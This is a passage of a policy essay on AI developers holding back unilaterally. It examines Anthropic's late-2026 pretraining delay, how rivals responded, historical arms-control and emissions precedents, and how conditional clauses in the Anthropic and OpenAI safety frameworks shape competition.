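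### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November 2026, is the most useful case because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data.

Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants the benefits of AI, fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and believes companies can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this. But he thinks developers are now in the most dangerous period and need to slow down enough to get through it. He says the company's voluntary measures demonstrate its belief in the laws he proposes.

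Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay itself. It wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft, and to improve the model's alignment. The work includes the following measures:

- Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can enter.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
- It is replacing outside software with its own, to give attackers fewer ways in.
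- It is revising the data and the practice tasks it uses in training.
- It checks whether important new algorithms are safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting model, before it uses them in training.

Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the employees moving to this work include some of the company's senior technical leaders. Most of those who had already moved came from the teams that train and run its models. This makes the delay more credible, because a company that only wanted to appear cautious could have left its best engineers where they were.

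Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Tech Trenches describes the pause more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Human researchers can use the time to study the new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Staff can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei compares such limits to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

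Amodei wants the law to require every company at or near the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference gives some idea of how much less a company is willing to do alone than under a common rule, though Amodei describes Anthropic's wait as an experiment that the company may extend.

### How much Anthropic gave up

The delay costs Anthropic little in current sales, because customers would not have seen the product for months anyway. The main drawback is a later start on the next generation of models. Amodei expects the smaller research that continues to make up for only part of that lost time.

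The six-week delay is large compared with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, but it doesn't return the company to its earlier pace. If Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks and then worked at the doubled speed METR found for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make about 77% more progress than in the year before.

Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that outsiders can't check the delay. Anthropic had not published the original date, it may not reveal when training starts, and it decides when its safeguards are good enough. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, but Anthropic would still choose the standard for its safeguards. It has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the original announcement, because delaying hurts Anthropic more as rivals catch up.

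Anthropic had also disclosed part of the announcement earlier. On 26 October, it told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. It warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, even the blog's author believes that Anthropic really postponed something. But an attentive rival could have known about the delay from the prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay.

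The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November is hard to interpret for another reason. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy them. Some of the demand had nothing to do with the delay, so we can't tell from the price whether investors welcomed it.

Anthropic had other interests in slowing down. Better security protects its most valuable property from theft as well as the public from harm. Critics also suspect that it wants rules to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, which gave critics a new argument.

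The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is public and many voters distrust the industry. Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic, leave it liable for harm, and let states pass stricter laws in most areas. These terms make the proposals a less attractive way to protect Anthropic's market, though a large company can still afford audits more easily than a small one.

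In his review of the essay, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company in the near term. At other times, he writes, it doesn't, or circumstances leave it little choice. The November delay looks more like doing the right thing than having little choice, because nobody outside the company is known to have forced it.

### How rivals responded to the delay

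A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

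OpenAI proposes to set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it.

That is a commitment to disclose information, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from step-by-step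 reasoning.

Much of OpenAI's statement was probably ready before Amodei's essay appeared, though the timing makes it look like a reply. Pachocki had presented the perplexity idea on 22 November, and Amodei welcomed it in his essay as a step towards a common measure, so on this point Anthropic was responding to OpenAI. OpenAI's statement also came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, a natural day for a statement about the future of AI.

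OpenAI said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and gave its September pause as an example of the disadvantage of unilateral restraint. Anthropic released models during that pause, then delayed in November while Google released Neon. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want a slower pace, but so far they have mostly slowed down at different times. As a result, each has less protection from competition by the other, and customers still have a newer model to buy.

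Google gave little sign of wanting to slow down. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying, in an interview reported on the day of Amodei's essay, that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He promised that people would continue to oversee the AI systems that now help to improve Gemini. Morris reports that reaching AGI first remains the company's fixed aim. These remarks were not a reply to Anthropic, but they matter because a rival's willingness to follow can change with its leadership. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Kavukcuoglu replaced him in August.

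The positions of Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are less clear. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that society must not agree to hand itself over to AI, but he was responding to reports about Claude's mathematical abilities, not to the delay. Musk expressed support for pacing in September, before there was a delay for xAI to match. Developers seldom publish when they plan to start training, so if any of them decided to wait, outsiders might not know for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a cooperative rival would still be racing at this point.

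Amodei doesn't rely on other developers to follow voluntarily. He says only a law can ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News. He would succeed if a legislature acted sooner because Anthropic had shown that a developer can withstand a delay. A few days is far too short a time to judge whether that will happen.

### What the cases can prove

AI developers have matched rivals' promises much faster than their pauses. OpenAI copied the pledge on evaluators in a weekend, but no company is known to have withheld a chatbot because Anthropic did in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other in August 2026, but each was investigating its own security incident. Incidents at both companies around the same time would produce the same pattern even if neither was responding to the other.

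When one developer held back, how quickly others filled the gap depended on what they already had. OpenAI could replace Anthropic at the Pentagon within hours because it had a suitable model, while the first public copy of the full-size GPT-2 took six months to appear. Such a delay is valuable if someone uses the time, as the partners with access to Mythos did. Refusing a customer who has another supplier achieves less, unless the refusal changes the terms the other supplier accepts.

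The record is too small for firmer conclusions, with only eight episodes, several of which overlap and all of which involve the same two companies. It also leaves out unannounced restraint and can't show what each rival would otherwise have done. Rivals can respond to restraint, since OpenAI matched a specific pledge and said it was doing so. But none of the cases is a clear example of a rival giving up months of progress because another company had done so first.

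| Case | What the developer gave up | Who followed, and how soon | Who moved into the gap | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Openness, for nearly nine months | One student who had trained a copy, within months; perhaps Google in 2020 | Two graduates released a copy after six months | Publicity; later secrecy was also profitable |
| Claude, 2022 | An early lead in chatbots | No known follower | OpenAI, with ChatGPT that November | Anthropic may not have been ready for a mass launch |
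| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | OpenAI and Google limited some models about five months after the announcement | Open-weight models gained some similar abilities by October | Each company feared blame for attacks |
| Pentagon terms, 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other business | OpenAI claimed the same two limits within hours, but signed | OpenAI, within hours | Pressure from OpenAI's users and staff; Anthropic gained customers |
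| August pauses, 2026 | Some training time | Anthropic, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement | No clear case | Both had security incidents; employees had called for a slower pace |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Some secrecy and staff time | OpenAI pledged to match it the same weekend | No gap to fill | Low cost; pressure after the summer's incidents |
| OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Training time and an October release | Anthropic delayed a model in November, for its own stated reasons | Anthropic and Google had newer models on sale | Rivals had planned their releases earlier; OpenAI's model had failed internal tests |
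| Anthropic's November delay, 2026 | At least six weeks of pretraining | OpenAI offered proposals and data within hours; too early to judge others | Too early to judge; Google was already releasing new models | OpenAI had prepared its ideas earlier; Anthropic also gained security and publicity |

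## What happened in other fields when one side held back first?

States have been halting weapons tests, giving up weapons and cutting greenhouse gas emissions for decades, so we have had more time to see how others responded than we have had with AI developers. In each case we can ask what the first mover gave up, whether others could check it, who followed, and what the first mover lost.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

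By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent more than six years trying to agree on limits to nuclear testing. On 10 June President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

Kennedy gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could continue testing underground. The promise was also easy to check, since other countries can detect radioactive material from an atmospheric explosion from far away. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving them out of the agreement meant that the countries did not need to inspect each other's territory.

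According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Soviet Union agreed to a crisis hotline ten days after the speech, and on 25 July it agreed with the United States and Britain on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The sequence resembles Osgood's GRIT because it began with a limited step that the other side could see.

But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, already wanted an agreement. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) quotes a letter he had sent Kennedy months earlier, saying the time had come to end nuclear tests for good. Kennedy had his own reason to hurry. In March he had said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, according to the Arms Control Association's *Five Decades Since JFK's Call for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy's promise probably helped the talks along, but it didn't have to change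 Khrushchev's mind. It also did little to slow the arms race, since both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August. He extended the halt several times, and it lasted about 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains why President Reagan's government didn't do the same.

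Timing was one reason the United States did not join the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had nearly completed its own programme. American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and that a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

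Many officials also distrusted any halt without verification. They remembered that Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly started again three years later. Gorbachev made matters worse by announcing the moratorium publicly a day after writing to Reagan privately, which looked like propaganda in Washington. Reagan's government invited Soviet experts to observe an American test, but it hurried to publicise the offer before Gorbachev could speak, and the Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction.

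The moratorium achieved more later. It helped revive talks on testing, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment. That work helped them ratify, in 1990, two older treaties limiting the size of underground tests. Some scholars also credit Gorbachev's persistence with reducing Western suspicion. The Soviet Union gave up 19 months of testing for these gains, but it could resume when it chose.

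An AI developer that finishes a model and then calls for a pause invites the suspicion Reagan felt. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after launching two models. A rival halfway through a training run could reasonably think Anthropic had picked a convenient moment.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for use on or near a battlefield. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched ones and remove those on its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

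Bush was prepared to make these cuts even if Gorbachev did nothing. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and Bush hoped the Soviet Union would secure or destroy its own weapons. He also wanted to save money. The American navy was already interested in getting rid of some of its nuclear missiles, and the Gulf War had shown that precise conventional weapons could fill much of the same role. But Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and his staff considered the nuclear weapons stationed abroad essential for reassuring allies.

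Several of Gorbachev's advisers doubted the American offer was genuine. But the Soviet economy was in crisis, and one official estimated that matching the cuts would save 11 billion roubles. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush had also taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Relations were much better than in 1985, and this time Bush explained his plan to Gorbachev by telephone before announcing it.

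The two sides acted without an agreed way of checking each other. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe this as trading durability for speed. Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty, but the United States wasn't ready, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. There is still no legal limit on these weapons, and most outside estimates give Russia several times as many as the United States. Even so, the cuts were substantial. The total American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, as Koch notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, although other reductions were also under way.

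Gorbachev's reply in 1991 included another one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time it prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American halt, which became law in October 1992. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States has kept to it ever since. Gorbachev's 1985 halt had failed, but this one came after the Cold War had ended and both countries had finished modernising their weapons.

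### Nixon and biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His science advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the country had only a limited supply. It also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon kept the right to do defensive research and kept America's chemical weapons.

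The United States tried to show that it had kept its word. It destroyed its stocks publicly, converted the facilities to other uses, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of them. But a Russian expert later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans no matter what they did.

Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 they accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, opened for signature in April 1972.

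The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

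The United States probably lost little militarily by giving up its biological weapons, because it could still retaliate with nuclear ones. Keeping them would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, which had existed alongside the American one for decades. But the treaty may have made other governments less watchful, and for about twenty years they faced a much greater danger than they knew. The renunciation still helped create a rule that most countries accept, and it ended one of the two largest programmes.

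The United States could withstand being deceived because it had a stronger weapon in reserve. An AI developer that stops building its most capable models has no such reserve, so a rival that promised to stop and secretly continued could do it far more harm. The case also shows why a rival's signature on an agreement is weak evidence that the rival has also stopped.

### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

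In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. A Russian test the previous November had created more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track, any of which could damage other satellites.

The promise was narrow. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the United States had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a weapon designed for this purpose. It can still develop such missiles and use them in a war, and the promise doesn't cover other space weapons. In 2026 the secretary of the US Air Force confirmed that the country had put weapons in orbit but didn't say what they were, according to *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

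The promise is relatively easy to check because many countries can detect the debris from a destroyed satellite. The State Department made this point when it announced the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same promise. By October 2023, 37 states had made it, including the United States (Sooi 2023, *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*). By January 2025 the total had reached only 38 (Secure World Foundation, *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*), so more than 100 states had voted for the resolution without making the promise themselves.

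Besides the United States, only Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in this way, and none of the three joined. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Nearly all the states that followed the United States therefore gave up something they had never done. An AI safety pledge could also attract dozens of companies without affecting the few that build the most capable models.

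Russia and China say they want a binding treaty on space weapons in general. They also accuse the United States of trying to stop others from developing an ability it has already tested. A Chinese interviewee told Sooi that keeping the option to test had value as a deterrent, and that China's refusal didn't mean it planned another test. A Russian interviewee said his country voted as it did partly because its adversaries were promoting the resolution.

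Neither country is known to have carried out another such test by January 2025, but that is weak evidence of restraint. Sixteen destructive tests took place between 1968 and the American pledge, about one every three and a half years, so a gap of under three years is not unusual.

In a comment published with Bidgood and Revill's study, the political scientist Tong Zhao says he thinks Russia and China oppose proposals from Washington more strongly than they would the same proposals from a neutral country. He suggests letting others take the lead and the credit. For AI, this is a reason for an independent organisation such as METR to propose a safeguard, even if one company adopts it first.

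### How much do cuts in emissions leak?

Climate policy has better data because countries publish their energy use, trade and emissions. The carbon leakage rate is the rise in other countries' emissions divided by the cut that caused it. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the rest of the world emits 14 million tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 14% and the net reduction is 86 million tonnes.

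Leakage has two main causes. Factories that face a carbon price may lose business to competitors abroad that don't. And when one country burns less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall, so other countries burn more. Similarly, if one AI developer cancels an order for chips, chip prices could fall and its rivals could buy more.

Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies and found that leakage rates averaged 14% and mostly fell between 5% and 25%. These figures come from economic models, whose results can vary widely with their assumptions. In one version of a model by Babiker (2005), the rate reaches 130%, which means that cuts by some countries would raise the world's total emissions. Observed leakage has been smaller so far. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had moved manufacturing emissions abroad, but carbon prices were low in the period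 they studied, and the EU gave many factories free permits.

An average of 14% is far below the nearly complete replacement that followed Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. When a company turns down a contract, the customer still wants the work done and can hire someone else. Insulating one country's houses gives people abroad only one reason to heat theirs more, which is slightly cheaper fuel.

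### Cutting first and then negotiating

In a 1991 paper, the economist Michael Hoel identified a different problem with unilateral emissions cuts. If countries never negotiate, a cut by one leads others to emit somewhat more, because each additional tonne now does less damage. This increase is smaller than the original cut, so total emissions still fall.

If the countries do negotiate afterwards, total emissions can end up higher than if nobody had cut first. A country that has committed to a cut would lose more if the talks failed, because it would still have to pay for the cut. The other country would lose less, because it would still benefit from that cut. This weakens the first country's bargaining position, so the other can agree to do less.

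Suppose two countries would each agree to cut emissions by 10 million tonnes if the other did the same. If the first commits to 8 million before the talks, it has only 2 million left to trade, and the second may offer only 2 million in return. The total cut would then be 12 million tonnes instead of 20 million. Hoel's model leaves out the possibility that the first country persuades others by its example. But an AI developer that hopes its restraint will lead to an agreement with its rivals could face the same problem.

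### Solar power

Early demand for solar power made it cheaper, which helped other countries cut emissions. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Other countries also subsidised solar power, and manufacturers built larger factories and improved their methods. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. Capacity doubled roughly nine times between 2000 and 2020, which at that rate implies a fall in price of about 87%.

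Some of this would have happened without subsidies, because researchers were improving solar cells anyway. But in *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2023) estimates that subsidies increased solar power installed worldwide by 49% between 2010 and 2015, even without counting the innovation they encouraged. He also finds that a subsidy in one country increases solar power elsewhere, because manufacturers that sell worldwide invest in reducing their costs.

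German consumers paid heavily for their country's early solar subsidies through their electricity bills, and several leading German solar manufacturers later went bankrupt as Chinese companies took over the market. Other countries could then buy cheap panels even if they did not care about the climate or trust Germany to keep its promises.

Germany made solar panels cheaper by spending money on them as an alternative. Simply using less electricity would not have had that effect. An AI developer likewise helps its rivals more if it uses a pause to develop a cheaper safeguard and publishes it. Anthropic's cheaper classifiers are a small example.

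### Which first moves did rivals follow?

The arms-control cases can be compared on three features that might explain why rivals followed:

| First move | Could others check it? | Could the first mover spare what it gave up? | Did the main rival already want something similar? | Did the main rival follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within weeks |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Only partly | Yes | Only as part of a wider ban | Publicly yes, secretly no |
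| All nuclear tests, 1985 | Only partly | Probably, for a time | No | No |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | No agreed method | Mostly | Yes | Yes, within days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No, they wanted a broader treaty | No |

Being easy to check was neither necessary nor sufficient for a rival to match the other side's restraint. Russia and China rejected the anti-satellite pledge although anyone could check it, while Gorbachev matched Bush's cuts without any agreed inspections. Checking matters more for whether restraint lasts and whether anyone notices if it ends. The Soviet Union could join the ban on biological weapons and break it for two decades because nobody could inspect its laboratories.

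In every case, the first mover could spare most of what it gave up, so low military value doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either. It may explain why these countries were willing to go first. It also means we can learn little from these cases about giving up something essential, as an AI developer would if it stopped building its best models.

Few parties had to agree in the two clear successes, but just as few had to agree in 1985. The number of followers can also be misleading. Thirty-seven countries joined the United States in its anti-satellite pledge, but none of the three countries whose tests it was meant to stop supported it.

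Whether the rival followed is most closely linked to what it already wanted. It didn't have to share the first mover's fear. In 1991 Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, while the Soviet government badly needed to save money. An AI company might likewise follow a pause because it needs time to repair its own security. But if a rival already wants to slow down, the first move may add less than it seems, because the rival might soon have agreed anyway.

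Bidgood and Revill suggest that holding back first is more likely to succeed when weapons development has levelled off. This is discouraging for AI companies, because AI development is still accelerating. In 2026 each company is more like the United States in 1985, because it is developing a new generation of technology and has reason to suspect anyone who proposes to stop.

All these patterns rest on five cases that people remember because something dramatic happened. Bidgood and Revill warn against generalising from the three they study in detail. It is also easier to say that a rival was ready to follow once we know that it did. Less famous cases are harder to classify. India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without a treaty between them. Russia promised in 2019 not to deploy certain missiles in any region before the United States did, and ended that promise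 in August 2025. Supporters think the promise slowed the arms race in Europe, while sceptics think Russia couldn't have built the missiles any sooner.

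## Should a developer promise to stop alone, or only if others stop too?

An AI developer can promise restraint only as long as others hold back too, or regardless of what they do. Kennedy took the first approach in 1963, when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Nixon took the second in 1969, when he gave up biological weapons. The wording of the promise affects how rivals respond and how easily the developer can abandon it later.

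### Four forms of promise

An unconditional promise commits a developer to hold back no matter what its rivals do. A conditional promise applies only if named others hold back too, or only while some stated fact remains true. A promise with an escape clause starts out unconditional but releases the developer if a rival behaves badly enough. A developer can also promise to adopt any safeguard that a rival has shown to be better than its own.

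In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, developers A and B each earn 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. One that races alone earns 12. If B believes A's promise and A can see what B does, B's payoffs are:

| A's promise | If B holds back | If B races |
|---|---|---|
| To hold back whatever B does | 10 | 12 |
| To hold back only if B does | 10 | 1 |
| To hold back unless B races | 10 | Between 1 and 12 |

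The unconditional promise gives B a reason to race. In the stag hunt, where racing alone earns only 2, the same promise is enough to make B hold back. An unconditional promise therefore works on a rival that would race only for fear that the other developer will, but not on one that is tempted to race while the other holds back. A conditional promise can work on both, so it is useful to a developer that doesn't know which kind of rival it has.

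But if two developers each promise to stop if the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises, because neither has to stop first. A developer can also easily make a conditional promise if it expects its rival to refuse to stop.

With an escape clause, B's payoff from racing depends on how quickly A reacts. If A holds back for a share *w* of the race and the payoffs build up evenly, B earns 12*w* + (1 − *w*), which is more than 10 only if *w* is above about 82%. But an early lead may last, so A would probably have to react much sooner to deter B. A also judges for itself whether B has behaved badly enough to trigger the clause, and may use it as an excuse to race.

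If a developer promises to match the safeguards of its most careful rival, other developers lose less by adopting a safeguard first. Suppose a safeguard saves a developer $2 million in lawsuits but loses it $3 million from customers who leave for a less restrictive competitor. Adopting it alone costs the developer $1 million. If the competitor has promised to match the safeguard, those customers have no reason to leave, and the developer gains $2 million. But if every developer promises only to match, none of them has to improve anything.

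### Anthropic's changing clauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used all four forms. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund point out that the policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it.

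Anthropic made the exception much broader in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. In return, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

METR had suggested a clause of this kind when it first proposed such policies. It wanted any developer that used the clause to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. This requirement was meant to discourage developers from using the clause.

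Version 3.0, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The difference is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave, but it doesn't promise that these will be enough.

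Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is often. It then had to keep its safeguards under the old policy, but has no duty to delay under the new one.

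### When Anthropic would still delay

The new policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
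| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay |

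A highly capable model is one that could greatly accelerate the work of the best research teams. In practice, Anthropic asks whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified in April that AI capabilities must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough.

These commitments don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all its competitors have strong safeguards, so it has no obligation to delay, however dangerous its own model is. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison in a public report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

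Anthropic also remains free to pause when it doesn't have to. In the July 2026 version, it went slightly further and said it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, but rivals can't rely on a promise to consider something. Amodei presented the November 2026 delay as voluntary, so rivals can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do next time.

### Was Anthropic right to withdraw its promise?

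Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had argued for the change for about a year. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought the old promise had begun to interfere with this work. The next level of safeguards seemed to require protection against theft by states, which he thought Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without pausing, potentially for years.

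He also thinks a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong action when circumstances change. He doesn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, so he would rather companies admitted that early. He argues that waiting until the promise became inconvenient would have taught other developers that they could drop theirs when it became inconvenient too.

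Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, reach a similar conclusion after a more negative first reaction. They consider whether Anthropic should have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because a company relying on the clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

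Critics reply that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it wants hasn't committed itself to anything. One says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Others say people chose their careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression, though he has seen few specific examples of people who relied on it. He adds that revising the policy wasn't easy and took a year of work.

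The critics' argument also applies to Anthropic's later promises. Suppose a rival will hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that Anthropic will too. If a promise from Anthropic used to make the rival 80% confident and now makes it only 40% confident, the same promise is no longer enough. How much trust Anthropic lost depends on how much it had. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so observers like them lost little trust in it after the withdrawal.

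Anthropic could make its next promise harder to withdraw. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, but the company can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A six-month notice period would give rivals and governments time to react, and giving an outside body a veto would make the promise even harder to withdraw.

### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI has made one promise that depends on a rival being careful and another that depends on a rival being careless. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

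OpenAI has promised that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. If rivals believed this promise, it would reward caution, because the most careful leader would get OpenAI's help instead of its competition. It would also prevent a dangerous race at the end. But OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are, and it would have to admit that it was losing. It isn't known to have applied the promise to any rival, including Anthropic.

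In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

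These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than Anthropic's 2024 clause. But OpenAI would still make the judgement itself, and a rival that wants looser standards across the industry could help bring them about by loosening its own.

### How the least careful developer can lower everyone's standard

Suppose developer A blocks 99% of requests for help making weapons, B blocks 95% and C blocks 80%. If each receives 1,000 such requests, 260 get through in total.

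A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's. B points out that attackers can already use C, and relaxes its safeguards to block 85%. A now has two competitors with weaker safeguards, and lowers its own block rate to 90%. Both are still stricter than C, as their clauses require, but 450 requests get through. C is also under less pressure to improve, because its nearest competitor now blocks 85% instead of 95%.

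B's reasoning is a form of the replacement argument, and it would be correct only if every attacker B turned away got the same help from C.

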